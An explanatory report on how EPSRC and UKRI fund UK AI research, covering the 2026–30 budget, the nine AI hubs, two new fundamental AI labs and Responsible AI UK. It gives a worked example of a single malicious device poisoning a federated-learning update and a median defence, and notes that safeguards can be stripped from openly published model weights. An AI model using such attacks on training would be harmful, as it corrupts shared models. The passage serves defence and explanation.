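# EPSRC funding for UK AI research hubs and responsible AI programmes

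## What EPSRC is and how its money reaches AI researchers

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) is the British public body that funds university research in computing, mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences. It pays for most public university research on the technical foundations of AI. EPSRC is one of seven research councils inside UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). UKRI also contains Research England, which gives block grants to English universities, and Innovate UK, which supports companies. UKRI gets its money from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The same ministry houses the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's centre for research on the risks of advanced AI.

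Much of the work covered here is called responsible AI, AI safety or alignment. Responsible AI is work on making AI systems fair, accountable, lawful and trustworthy where people use them. AI safety is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Alignment, usually treated as part of AI safety, is the problem of making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. UKRI uses all three terms in its AI strategy without defining them, so a grant's label does not reliably show what research it funds.

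### Who decides what

Ministers set UKRI's budget and broad priorities but do not pick projects. Sir Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, told MPs that UKRI is an arm's-length body that advises the government, but that ministers "ultimately set the objectives for the organisation" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI)*, 2026). The Higher Education and Research Act 2017, which created UKRI, put the Haldane principle into law. Under this principle, decisions on individual proposals should follow an expert assessment of their quality, such as peer review.

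Officials turn ministers' priorities into funding competitions. Until recently, most of them worked within individual research councils. Chapman told the committee that every council had been putting money into subjects such as AI, which made it hard to see one coherent programme or to hold anyone responsible for it. UKRI is now replacing these separate efforts with single programmes for AI and other priority sectors, each under one senior official. Charlotte Deane, EPSRC's executive chair, is responsible for the AI programme, including money that other parts of UKRI help to spend.

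The councils keep control of research that applicants propose themselves. EPSRC's Council, a board of academics and industry figures, expressed some unease about the new arrangement, according to its December 2025 minutes (EPSRC, 2025). Members wanted UKRI to keep a balance between industrial priorities and broader research, and thought the strategic funding models might make research jobs less stable.

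### From call to grant

A large award usually begins with a call, a public notice that sets the subject, the funding and the rules. *Mathematical and computational foundations of artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Cambridge data-science centre C2D3, advertised one such call to researchers. EPSRC wanted up to three hubs that would bring mathematicians and computer scientists together to work on the theory behind AI. The wording of the call ruled out most other kinds of AI research, so EPSRC had already done much to steer the research before it chose any hubs.

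Teams first submitted outlines, which are short statements of the idea and the people behind it. According to UKRI's *Artificial intelligence and robotics theme*, panels chose among the outlines in 2023. Successful teams then write full proposals. In EPSRC's usual procedure, expert reviewers score and comment on each proposal, applicants may respond, and a panel ranks the proposals after weighing them with the reviews and responses. EPSRC funds proposals in ranked order until the budget runs out. The grant goes to the university, which employs the staff and accounts for the spending. The winners were among nine AI research hubs worth £80 million announced in February 2024. Applicant-led grants normally don't require an outline.

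The process is slow. Chapman put the time from idea to investment at around 200 days, and UKRI aims to at least halve processing times by 2031. From October 2026 it is making more use of interviews for riskier awards and of distributed peer review, in which applicants to a scheme assess one another's proposals. It is also testing an initial sift by its own staff. It is starting AI-assisted assessment with a retrospective trial, which compares a system's assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. That caution looks sensible. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a body called CRANE agreed to reassess every application to a cybersecurity funding call after a backlash against non-human review.

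### What a grant covers

UKRI normally pays 80% of a research project's full economic cost (FEC), which is its whole cost, including a share of the university's buildings, computing and administration. The university covers the remaining 20%.

Universities say the real gap is wider. Paul Boyle, vice-chancellor of Swansea University, told the Public Accounts Committee's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) inquiry that the share reaching universities was about 70%, which would leave £300,000 to find on the same project. Universities used to cover the gap with fees from international students, but that income has shrunk, so winning a grant can add to a university's deficit. Boyle cited a survey by Universities UK, the vice-chancellors' body, in which about a fifth of universities had already begun cutting back research and development.

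The 80% rule also explains why the same award can be reported at two different values. In UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab* call, the initial 18-month research grant could have a full economic cost of up to £7.5 million, of which EPSRC would pay up to £6 million. A separate training grant of up to £1.9 million could be funded at up to 100%. The opening phase could therefore be reported as up to £9.4 million of research and training or up to £7.9 million of public money.

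### The routes by which EPSRC funds AI

Researchers can propose their own AI projects to EPSRC at any time, provided most of the work is in engineering and the physical sciences. Standard grants are the main type of applicant-led funding, and programme grants support larger teams. A July 2024 copy of EPSRC's grants database, covering all its subjects, listed 1,585 awards under the main standard scheme. They were worth £2.01 billion in total, or about £1.3 million each on average. The 80 programme grants averaged nearly £6 million.

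EPSRC chooses the field for its **strategic centres**, and universities compete to run these large programmes. They include the nine hubs, two laboratories at Oxford and University College London, and Responsible AI UK, a £30.7 million programme led from the University of Southampton. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) reported the two laboratories' £60 million award in June.

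**Doctoral training centres** take PhD students in yearly cohorts and train them together. UKRI put £100 million into 16 AI centres in 2018 and another £117 million into 12 new ones in 2023. The 12 new centres will train around 900 students over eight years, at roughly £130,000 of UKRI money per student. Their first cohort started in the 2024–25 academic year. Ministers announced five more AI centres in March 2024 under EPSRC's own doctoral scheme, so some official counts are 17 rather than 12.

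Fellowships fund named individuals. The Turing AI Fellowships, which EPSRC runs on UKRI's behalf, began in 2019 with £46 million for 30 fellows, and a later £20 million paid for five fellows at a more senior level. On 16 November 2026 UKRI announced another 20 fellows with over £39 million, or about £2 million each. Only three of the 20 hold Global Fellowships, which are meant to attract leading AI researchers to Britain. The other 17 are experts in other disciplines who will use AI in their own work, including an economic historian reading more than a million handwritten wills. Some of that work may also contribute to AI research. For example, Jocelyn Monroe, a physicist at Oxford, will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy systems for spotting very rare events. Even so, describing the whole £39 million as funding for research on AI would overstate it.

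EPSRC also manages money that belongs to UKRI as a whole. The fellowships now fall under UKRI's AI programme, as does a 2026 competition for research on explainable AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can understand. The government's grants website lists this competition, UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* call, at up to £10 million over two years. Another notice of the same competition, dated August 2026 and listing UKRI and EPSRC as funders, gives a total fund of £12.05 million and a maximum award of £602,500. Full economic cost probably explains the difference, because 80% of £12.05 million is £9.64 million.

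### The budget for 2026 to 2030

DSIT has allocated UKRI £38.6 billion for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. In its budget document, UKRI divides the sum into four parts, which officials call buckets: £14.5 billion for curiosity-driven research, £8.3 billion for government and societal priorities, £7.4 billion for innovative companies, and £8.4 billion for the institutes, training and infrastructure that support the rest. About £1.58 billion, or 4% of the total, is targeted at AI.

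| £ million | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, under government priorities | 143 | 254 | 340 | 397 | 1,133 |
| AI, under support for companies | 101 | 109 | 115 | 127 | 452 |
| EPSRC applicant-led research, all subjects | 292 | 294 | 288 | 295 | 1,170 |
| UKRI total | 9,220 | 9,589 | 9,791 | 9,986 | 38,586 |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because UKRI rounded the figures.)

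Funding for AI research under government priorities nearly triples. It is the biggest beneficiary of growth in that category, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025). EPSRC's applicant-led budget, the largest of any council's, rises by 1% in cash terms between the first and last years.

None of these rows shows EPSRC's spending on AI. UKRI now gives a breakdown by council only for applicant-led research, and EPSRC's £1.17 billion there also has to cover chemistry, materials, mathematics and many other subjects. The AI rows combine money from several councils and include work that UKRI will carry out for DSIT. They omit most PhD funding, which is in the supporting bucket and has no separate AI line, and the £750 million for a national supercomputing service at Edinburgh, which is listed separately. In the foreword to UKRI's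 AI strategy, Deane calls the targeted money "only part of our investment in AI".

Any figure for EPSRC's AI spending depends on what counts as AI, so better bookkeeping alone would not settle it. UKRI's *Artificial intelligence technologies*, which describes the EPSRC research area of that name, reserves the category mainly for fundamental advances and assigns applications to other subjects. A project using machine learning to design batteries could count as AI spending under one definition and energy research under another.

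Official totals exist for wider portfolios. UKRI's February 2024 announcement of the hubs, *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations*, quotes its then chief executive, Ottoline Leyser, on a "£1bn portfolio" of AI investments. In January 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, gave the same figure for the country's publicly funded AI research and development, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Both figures cover much more than EPSRC, and a portfolio includes commitments that run over several years, so neither can be used as an annual budget. EPSRC's own AI theme page, last updated on 12 November 2026, lists amounts for individual investments but no total. Adding them up would mix finished programmes with others that run into the 2030s, and EPSRC's money with UKRI's.

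### The pauses of 2026 and the dispute over the budget

The change of system interrupted some funding. According to a University of Cambridge summary, early in 2026 EPSRC delayed the launch of its Prosperity Partnerships, which pair universities with businesses, by about eight weeks to April. It had already paused programme grants in areas such as quantum technologies, energy, decarbonisation and manufacturing. The university did not name AI among these areas. The Medical Research Council and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council went further and stopped taking applicant-led proposals for a time. Chapman told MPs that the pauses were temporary while the councils moved to new schemes, and that EPSRC's applicant-led route was already permanently open.

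Researchers were not reassured, and the chair of a House of Lords committee told Vallance of "considerable disquiet" among scientists, in evidence published by the UK Parliament. The angriest were physicists and astronomers who depend on another council, the Science and Technology Facilities Council, which has to save £162 million by 2029–30. Chapman replied in February, "We are not having any cuts". By this account, the council's budget was flat, but electricity, exchange rates and an overlong list of projects had pushed up its costs. That distinction makes little difference to a laboratory about to lose a post. *Future of UK physics threatened by 'ruinous' funding cuts* (Banks, 2026) reported that by July the Institute of Physics was calling the cuts "ruinous" and several international projects had been cancelled. UKRI has since promised to keep support for postdoctoral researchers in particle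 physics, astronomy and nuclear physics at least at its 2025–26 level. In November, Times Higher Education's *UKRI's 'move fast and break things' attitude 'damaging system'* (2026) still reported warnings of a "spiral of decline" in universities.

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, also complained that without comparable figures for earlier years, nobody could tell what the new model had changed. Chapman replied that UKRI had never coded its old grants by purpose and that doing so now would be costly. UKRI's best estimate was that the split had barely changed, with about half going to curiosity-driven research and a quarter each to applied research and companies. Chapman offered the committee the high-level mapping behind that estimate and apologised for UKRI's poor communication with researchers. UKRI has defended the changes more broadly by saying they will bring stronger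 growth, better research outcomes and faster decisions, a claim it repeated in October 2026.

Onwurah's point is harder to answer, and it applies to AI. The AI line may be a large real increase, or it may partly consist of money the councils were already spending on AI under other headings. The published tables don't show which. Chapman assured MPs that no council's budget for applicant-led research was declining. That is true in cash terms over the four years, although EPSRC's budget for it dips by £6 million in 2028–29 before recovering. But a 1% rise over three years will almost certainly fall behind inflation, so AI researchers whose ideas fit none of UKRI's programmes will be competing for funding that buys less each year. Those whose ideas do fit can expect more money to compete for by 2030.

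## The nine AI research hubs and the £100 million package

On 6 February 2024 UKRI announced a "£100m boost in AI research", most of it for nine new research hubs. Another £9 million, from the government's International Science Partnerships Fund, would pay for research partnerships with the United States that EPSRC would run. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, another UKRI council, provided the rest through the Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) programme. The council put £2 million into ten six-month studies of what responsible AI means in areas such as policing and schools, and £7.6 million into a second phase of BRAID.

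Ministers also claimed a package of over £100 million that day, but their total covered different items. In her written statement to Parliament, *Tuesday 6th February 2024* (2024), Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, included £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills and left out BRAID's second phase.

| £ million | UKRI's count | Ministers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Nine research hubs | 80 | 80 |
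| UK–US partnerships | 9 | 9 |
| Ten BRAID scoping studies | 2 | 2 |
| Second phase of BRAID | 7.6 | – |
| Regulators' AI skills | – | 10 |
| Total | 98.6 | 101 |

The UK government's press release for the same package, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, also mentions £19 million for 21 business projects on trustworthy AI. Counting everything in both announcements gives a larger total of £127.6 million.

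Only the £80 million was EPSRC's own investment, and EPSRC had already set the hubs' budgets and drawn up shortlists by May 2023. But Viscount Camrose, then minister for AI, called the investment "only possible as a result of our pro-innovation approach to AI" on the day the government published its response to the AI regulation white paper consultation.

### How EPSRC chose the hubs

EPSRC ran separate competitions for theory and for applications. In the theory call, published by UKRI, it offered up to £20 million for up to three hubs on the mathematical and computational foundations of AI, with £6 million to £8 million for each. UKRI's *Artificial intelligence hubs for real data and for scientific and engineering research* describes the applications competition, which offered up to £60 million for up to six hubs. All the grants run for 60 months from February 2024, and EPSRC pays 80% of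 the full economic cost. Divided evenly among nine hubs over five years, the combined maximum of £80 million is about £1.8 million per hub per year.

The two calls were for different kinds of work. Applicants to the foundations competition could not propose applying existing AI methods to a new subject. The applied hubs had to develop new AI with the people who would use it, and those working on real-world data had to try their methods on partners' problems before the grant ended. Neither kind of hub could spend its grant on PhD students.

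At least seven teams reached the full-proposal stage in each of the two applied streams, according to UKRI's *Artificial Intelligence Hubs for Real Data* (2023) and a companion list (UKRI, 2023). Some were direct rivals, such as Andrew Cooper's team, which proposed the chemistry hub AIchemy, and that of another chemist, Leroy Cronin. EPSRC funded four hubs on real-world data and two on science and engineering.

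UKRI did not publish a breakdown of the £80 million when it announced the winners. The award figures below come from the universities and cover five of the nine hubs.

| Hub | Lead university | Director | Subject | Award given by university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Foundations* | | | | |
| ProbAI | Lancaster | Paul Fearnhead | Probability and uncertainty in AI | Over £9m |
| INFORMED-AI | Bristol | Sidharth Jaggi | Information theory for networks of AI systems | About £9m, by subtraction |
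| Erlangen AI Hub | Oxford | Michael Bronstein | Geometry, topology and probability for AI | – |
| *Real-world data* | | | | |
| CHAI | Edinburgh | Sotirios Tsaftaris | Causal reasoning in healthcare | £12m |
| AI for Collective Intelligence (AI4CI) | Bristol | Seth Bullock | Learning from data spread across people and devices | £12m |
| AI Hub in Generative Models | University College London (UCL) | David Barber | Customisable and reliable generative AI | – |
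| National Edge AI Hub | Newcastle | Rajiv Ranjan | AI on local devices under cyber attack | – |
| *Science and engineering* | | | | |
| AIchemy | Liverpool and Imperial | Andrew Cooper and Kim Jelfs | Chemical discovery with AI and robots | – |
| APRIL | Edinburgh | Themis Prodromakis | Design of electronic materials and microchips | £12m |

The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh secures £24 million boost for AI innovation* reports £12 million each for CHAI and APRIL. The University of Bristol's *Bristol scientists supercharge Artificial Intelligence in revolutionary £80 million national initiative* reports £21 million for Bristol's two hubs. *Funding award (£12m EPSRC AI Hub - AI4CI)* (2024), a post by the Bristol financial technology group FEL, assigns £12 million of that to AI4CI. Lancaster University's *Lancaster leads on new £9 million mathematics for AI research hub* reports £9 million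 for ProbAI.

These sums are hard to reconcile with £80 million. The five hubs would together take £54 million, leaving an average of only £6.5 million for each of the other four. The sums would also exceed EPSRC's limits. An applied hub could have a full cost of up to £12 million, of which EPSRC would pay at most £9.6 million, and its maximum for a foundations hub was £8 million.

The universities were almost certainly quoting full economic cost. At the 80% rate, EPSRC would pay about £43 million of their £54 million. That leaves nearly £37 million for the other four hubs, or about £9.2 million each, which fits the limits well. If the universities were quoting full economic cost, Edinburgh was wrong to describe its £24 million as EPSRC funding. EPSRC would pay about £19 million of it, and the universities in the two hubs would pay the rest.

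According to the partner lists in the Erlangen AI Hub's *EPSRC AI hubs*, Imperial College London takes part in seven of the nine hubs and Cambridge in five, although Cambridge leads none. The Newcastle hub involves 12 universities.

### ProbAI and the measurement of uncertainty

Most AI systems can attach a probability to an answer, but that probability is often a poor guide to whether the answer is right. The project summary for ProbAI (2024) proposes building probability into AI methods so that developers can represent uncertainty and explain it to users. Lancaster intends to apply this work in areas including weather forecasting, cyber security and infrastructure planning.

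The standard mathematical approach is Bayesian. Training an ordinary neural network produces one setting of its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A Bayesian method considers many settings, weights each by how well it fits the data and any prior knowledge, and averages their predictions:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here x is a new case, y is the outcome to predict, D is the training data and θ is a setting of the parameters. The first term inside the integral is the prediction from one setting, and the second is the weight given to that setting.

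Suppose ten plausible versions of a flood model each give a 50% chance that a river will burst its banks. The uncertainty probably lies in the weather. If five versions instead give 5% and five give 95%, the average is still 50%, but the versions disagree about how the river behaves, and more data could help resolve the disagreement. An engineer would want to know which situation applied before relying on the forecast.

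No one can compute this integral exactly for a network with billions of parameters, so researchers draw a sample of plausible settings or replace the true distribution with a simpler one. Both approaches can miss settings that matter, and a poor approximation may give wrong answers with high confidence. The hub's mathematicians could help, because ProbAI aims to develop algorithms that are rigorous and still work at large scale. The work is at an early stage in some areas. The Prob_AI Hub's *ProbAI Winter Newsletter 2025* (2025), published in December, introduced two researchers on the hub's doctoral prize fellowships who had only just started their projects.

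The most useful result for safety would be a system that reliably refers decisions to a person when its predictions are uncertain. Such a system must be calibrated, meaning that events it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. But a system can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about one group of patients and underconfident about another, and it can lose its calibration when conditions change. Calibration also doesn't prevent misuse, since a system that accurately estimated a cyber attack's chance of success would be more useful to attackers too.

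### CHAI and causal reasoning in healthcare

Hospital records show what happened to patients who received a treatment. Doctors need to know what the treatment itself did, and the two can be very different. In this invented example, a hospital gives a drug mainly to its sickest patients:

| | Given the drug | Survived | Not given the drug | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 800 | 480 (60%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
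| Mild cases | 200 | 190 (95%) | 800 | 720 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 670 (67%) | 1,000 | 820 (82%) |

Survival is higher with the drug among both severe and mild cases, but a model that learned only from the bottom row would estimate that the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points. The bottom row is misleading because severity affects both who gets the drug and who survives.

A causal method starts with an explicit assumption about what influences what, often drawn as a diagram. If severity is the only common cause, the effect of giving the drug to everyone follows from this formula:

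P(survive | do(drug)) = Σ P(survive | drug, severity) × P(severity)

The term "do" marks an intervention, rather than an observation of who received the drug. Half of the 2,000 patients are severe cases, so survival would be 77.5% if everyone took the drug and 70% if no one did. The drug raises survival by 7.5 percentage points.

In real health data, the important causes may be hidden in a scan or spread over years of appointments. A research poster from the CHAI Hub (2025) describes several approaches to this problem: linking low-level measurements to higher-level causes of brain disease progression, combining trial evidence with routine patient data to improve treatment suggestions, and planning sequences of treatments over time. The hub's researchers also generate counterfactuals, such as an estimate of how a patient's scan would look without the disease, which can help explain a model's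 output.

According to the CHAI Hub, Tsaftaris's team argues that AI models need theory as well as observation, and that models that use both will be fairer and easier to move from one setting to another. There is good reason to expect this, because a system that relies on one hospital's practices, such as which ward uses which scanner, may fail at the next hospital, while the biology of a disease should change much less. Imperial College London's grant summary, *CHAI*, lists clinical safety as an aim.

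The method's weak point is its assumption. If the hospital in the example had never recorded severity, the formula would have been useless, and more data of the same kind would not have helped. Two competent teams can draw different diagrams from the same records, and often cannot tell from those records which is right. Randomised trials remain the best check because they assign treatment by chance rather than by a doctor's judgement. CHAI's methods also won't prevent harm when staff misread or ignore a sound recommendation.

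### The National Edge AI Hub and cyber disturbances

Edge AI runs on or near the device that collects the data, such as a camera, vehicle or hospital monitor, so the data need not travel to a distant data centre. This saves time and can protect privacy, but it also leaves many small devices where attackers can reach them. The Newcastle hub studies how cyber attacks damage the quality of the data on these devices and the AI that learns from that data.

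Federated learning, a common way to train AI across many devices, illustrates the problem. Each device trains on its own data and sends a change to a central server, which averages the changes to update a shared model. Suppose nine devices send a change that would raise one of the model's parameters by 1, and an attacker who controls a tenth sends one that would lower it by 50. The average lowers the parameter by 4.1, so the attacker has reversed the direction of the update with a single device. If the server uses the median instead, the parameter rises by 1 and the attack fails.

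This defence could discard the most important reading because it is unusual, such as the first sign of rising water from a flood sensor far upstream. Medians also stop working once attackers control more than half of the devices. A good defence therefore has to distinguish rare events from false reports, ideally without collecting the raw data that edge computing was meant to keep local.

This kind of research protects AI from outsiders, which matters more as hospitals and transport networks come to depend on AI. It offers little protection against faults in a system's design. For example, a secure camera network can still run an inaccurate or discriminatory model.

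INFORMED-AI's work is closer to a concern of AI safety researchers, which is how groups of AI systems behave together. Jaggi's team at Bristol is using information theory, the mathematics behind modern communications, to study networks of interacting AIs, including how to guard against malicious ones. None of the nine hubs focuses mainly on aligning the most capable general-purpose models.

### Two new laboratories: SOFAIR and BOLD

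The hubs spread money over many fields and universities, but in March 2026 EPSRC invited bids for a single laboratory for fundamental AI research. UKRI wanted it to work on ideas that were too risky or too early-stage for commercial laboratories to pursue.

The opening 18-month research grant and the training grant, which covers at least ten PhD students, would together cost up to £9.4 million, of which EPSRC would pay £7.9 million. The five-year research grant that follows would have a full economic cost of up to £40 million, of which EPSRC would pay 80%, or £32 million. In total, EPSRC would pay up to £39.9 million of the laboratory's £49.4 million cost, and universities would have to find the remaining £9.5 million.

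Work was due to start on 1 May 2026, with a full application for the larger grant about six months later. EPSRC aimed to decide by the start of February 2027, well before the 18 months were up, so that the larger grant could begin in May and staff on temporary contracts would have enough notice if it did not. The PhD funding lasts six years whatever the outcome.

EPSRC used this two-step design because it was in a hurry. UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment Form* (2026) for the competition allows about two weeks between the deadline and the interviews. Officials chose to judge a team's vision and leadership first, and to examine partnerships and responsible innovation in more depth at the later review. Applicants had four pages for their vision and approach, one more for a work plan, and up to 500 words for ethics. This is a reasonable way to award £8 million quickly, but it makes the later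 review important, because assessors have to press questions about misuse and social harm after the laboratory has begun hiring.

In June EPSRC chose two winners instead of one. The Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab, led by UCL with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh, will look for new AI architectures that run on widely available hardware, which the University of Edinburgh says includes ordinary consumer computers. Its director is David Barber, who also leads the generative models hub. The British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab brings together Oxford, UCL and Imperial under Jakob Foerster of Oxford.

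The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) lists three research themes for BOLD. The first is an alternative to backpropagation, the standard training method, which works out how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts that parameter accordingly. The second is AI that learns and makes discoveries alongside people. The third is robots that learn from limited data using only their onboard computers. BOLD plans to recruit 12 fellows and 18 PhD students in its first phase.

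In *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*, the UK government said the change went "further than first planned", with two laboratories instead of one and up to £60 million over six years instead of £40 million. Ntumba, in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, puts BOLD's share at £30 million, a quarter less than the original offer for a single laboratory. UKRI is still initially giving each laboratory about £8 million, so the cut falls on later research funding, which drops from £32 million to about £22 million per laboratory and depends on an assessment UKRI scheduled for autumn 2026.

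### Can universities compete with new methods?

Foerster's case for BOLD is that Britain cannot win a global AI race by outspending the largest technology companies on data and computing, so it should look for fundamentally different ways to build AI. Foerster is plainly right about the spending. The original call guaranteed the winner 2 million hours a year on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, which is equivalent to running about 230 GPUs day and night. Leading companies use tens of thousands to train a single model. The government can also reschedule the laboratory's work if it needs the machines for a national crisis.

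It is less certain that new methods are an academic speciality. Academic researchers changed the field when they popularised backpropagation in 1986, long before companies could make much money from it. But researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. Companies with large research teams can fund risky research of their own, so university laboratories have to choose problems those companies are neglecting.

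BOLD needs far less computing power than a leading company, but testing new methods still takes a lot. Many ideas that look good in small experiments lose their advantage in larger models, and researchers can only find out which by testing them at increasing sizes. BOLD's leaders seem well aware of this. When they launched the laboratory in September, the University of Oxford named the chipmakers NVIDIA and AMD among its collaborators, and Foerster promised researchers "unprecedented computing resources".

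Keeping any advantage would be harder, because BOLD intends to publish its training software and model weights, the learned parameters that let others run a model. If BOLD found a way to train AI with a tenth of the computing power, a company could use the method to train a much larger model on the machines it already had. Britain would gain cheaper AI, but the richest companies might gain more. Publishing weights also creates a safety risk, because nobody can recall them and users can remove safeguards.

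So the argument supports public research better than it supports trying to win a race. It is strongest in areas where a small budget is not a serious handicap, such as mathematical theory or robots that must run on a battery. Open publication also lets outside researchers inspect systems that companies keep closed. To justify the remaining £44 million, the two laboratories should show that their methods keep their advantage over standard methods as models grow, when both are given the same computing power.

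## From Trustworthy Autonomous Systems to Responsible AI UK

The hubs and laboratories mainly develop new AI. EPSRC has also supported research on whether people can rely on AI in use, first through the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme of 2020 and then, from 2023, through Responsible AI UK (RAI UK). RAI UK kept the TAS hub's leader, but it covers a wider subject and distributes much of its funding itself.

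### The TAS programme

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car or a drone, is a machine or piece of software that takes in information, learns and makes decisions with little or no human control. UKRI committed £33 million to a programme to make such systems trustworthy. EPSRC managed the programme, which had begun as a proposal under its Big Ideas initiative.

About £12 million went to a coordinating hub at Southampton, with King's College London and Nottingham as partners, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. Sarvapali Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, led the hub. King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022) puts the hub's share at £11.7 million, including £4 million for small projects. The rest of the programme's funding was for research nodes, at £3 million each.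 Each would study one thing a trustworthy system needs, and the hub would connect the nodes' work.

Later in 2020 UKRI announced six nodes: verifiability at Leicester, governance and regulation at Edinburgh, trust at Heriot-Watt, resilience at York, security at Lancaster and functionality at Bristol. King's counts seven, and the budget is consistent with that. The hub and six nodes would cost £29.7 million, and a seventh would bring the total to £32.7 million. UKRI had probably kept money back for a later award.

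Radu Calinescu, who led the York node, went on to produce a useful technical result with RAI UK money, in a project called DOMINOS. Calinescu's team built software that checks the rules an autonomous system ought to follow. Suppose a home-care robot has two rules (an invented example):

- If the user falls, call a relative within two minutes.
- Never call a relative unless the user has agreed to it.

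Each rule is sensible, but when written as logic, the rules require the robot both to call and not to call if a user falls without having agreed to a call. This conflict is easy to spot with only two rules. When there are dozens from nurses, lawyers and engineers, software can search for such conflicts before the robot enters anyone's home. People still have to decide which rule should give way, and the software can't supply a rule that everybody forgot.

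The work won a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering, and the team is applying it to a robotic system for breast screening. Credit belongs to both TAS and RAI UK because the project built on Calinescu's earlier field of research but used later funding.

RAI UK credits the TAS hub with inspiring how PHAWM, one of RAI UK's largest projects, builds questions of responsibility into its research from the start.

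### What changed in 2023

Chloe Smith, then science secretary, announced RAI UK in June 2023 as part of a package for "trustworthy and secure" AI. The notes to the UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research* show that the label was applied loosely. RAI UK received £31 million, and 42 business feasibility studies on assessing AI shared £2 million. Another £8 million went to two Turing fellows, whose work included drug and food design and healthcare imaging. The remaining £13 million was for using AI to help reach net zero. Ministers said this money funded 13 projects, but the itemised list has 13 university awards covering seven projects.

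Ramchurn became RAI UK's chief executive, and all three universities from the TAS hub stayed. University College London, Queen's University Belfast, Cambridge, Glasgow and Swansea joined them. The scope widened from autonomous systems to all kinds of AI, including the generative models that had just become popular.

The bigger change was in who chose the projects. UKRI had funded the TAS nodes itself, while RAI UK runs competitions on UKRI's behalf and passes the money on. This can be quick. RAI UK published the full call for its keystone projects, its largest grants, on 30 November 2023, and the winners had to start by 1 May 2024, about 150 days later. UKRI's chief executive has said that about 200 days is typical.

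Teams had only 15 days to submit a compulsory expression of interest, which must have favoured those already in touch with the organisers. RAI UK tried to spread the opportunity by letting each applicant join only one bid and inviting only one full proposal per university. Its own investigators could not lead a keystone project or charge their time to it, but they could be co-investigators or advisers. Every project must also have a member of RAI UK's leadership on its advisory board. Some overlap between funder and funded is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes outside evaluation more important.

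### Where the £35 million goes

In 2024 UKRI added £4 million to the original £31 million, and by January 2026 RAI UK (2026) was describing itself as a £35 million programme. The headline figure in UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* combines £10.5 million from the original budget for three keystone projects with £1.4 million of the added £4 million for two smaller ones. UKRI intended the other £2.6 million to further support the programme's projects.

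Sources also differ on how long the programme lasts. In 2024 UKRI gave its length as four years, while King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* says five. RAI UK's call for keystone projects, *Keystone Projects* (2023), nearly resolves the difference. Projects could last up to 47 months from May 2024, with no extensions, so the last ones should finish at the end of March 2028. That is nearly five years after the programme was announced in June 2023 and nearly four after UKRI's statement.

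RAI UK has several funding streams, and RAI UK's *RAi Annual Report 2023 24* (2024) adds a set of skills projects.

| Stream | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Keystone projects | Large teams from several disciplines | £10.5m for three |
| Satellite projects | Public views of AI, and responsible AI's effect on productivity | £1.4m for two |
| Impact accelerators | Putting existing research to use | – |
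| International partnerships | Joint work with research organisations abroad | – |
| Skills projects | Courses and toolkits | – |
| Cornerstone projects | Research led by RAI UK's own postdoctoral staff | – |
| Collaboration grants | Short joint projects | About £200,000 for 11 |

RAI UK says it has put over £17 million into projects, so the four streams without a figure have probably received about £5 million between them. The remaining £18 million or so has to cover everything else, including staff, events, policy work and any later grants.

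RAI UK awarded most of its project money early. It had awarded £13 million by May 2024, while the 11 collaboration grants of January 2026 average only £18,000. One will help two NHS trusts evaluate software that drafts notes from spoken consultations. Another will examine AI's effect on the gender pay gap. Grants of this size can pay for workshops or a few months of a researcher's time, but they are unlikely to settle such large questions.

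Each keystone project received about £3.5 million, the most the call allowed. That sum covers 80% of full economic cost, so a project at the limit costs nearly £4.4 million. Teams also had to reserve a fifth of their funding and time for joint work they would agree on later with RAI UK, the hubs and others.

### PROBabLE Futures and uncertain evidence

Marion Oswald of Northumbria University leads PROBabLE Futures, which studies AI in policing, courts, prisons and probation. The tools it studies include face recognition, predictions of reoffending and language models. These tools produce probabilities, but the people who receive the results often need a yes-or-no answer.

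An invented example shows why this matters. A camera system scans 100,000 people, ten of whom are wanted by the police. It recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest, which is about 100 people. The chance that a flagged person is really wanted is

9 ÷ (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

An officer on the spot may know this and check carefully. But if the officer stops an innocent person and records the stop, a second tool may later count that record as a sign of risk. A probation officer or judge who sees the risk score cannot know that it began with an 8% chance. Testing each tool separately would miss the problem, so Oswald's team follows outputs from one part of the system to the next.

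The team studies AI that police forces and other agencies use, and examines whether safeguards such as independent scrutiny panels work. It has also gathered mock-trial studies from several countries on how uncertain AI evidence affects legal proceedings. Mock trials let researchers change one detail, such as whether a witness calls a result a "match" or gives its probability, while keeping everything else the same. They are limited because participants know nobody will go to prison.

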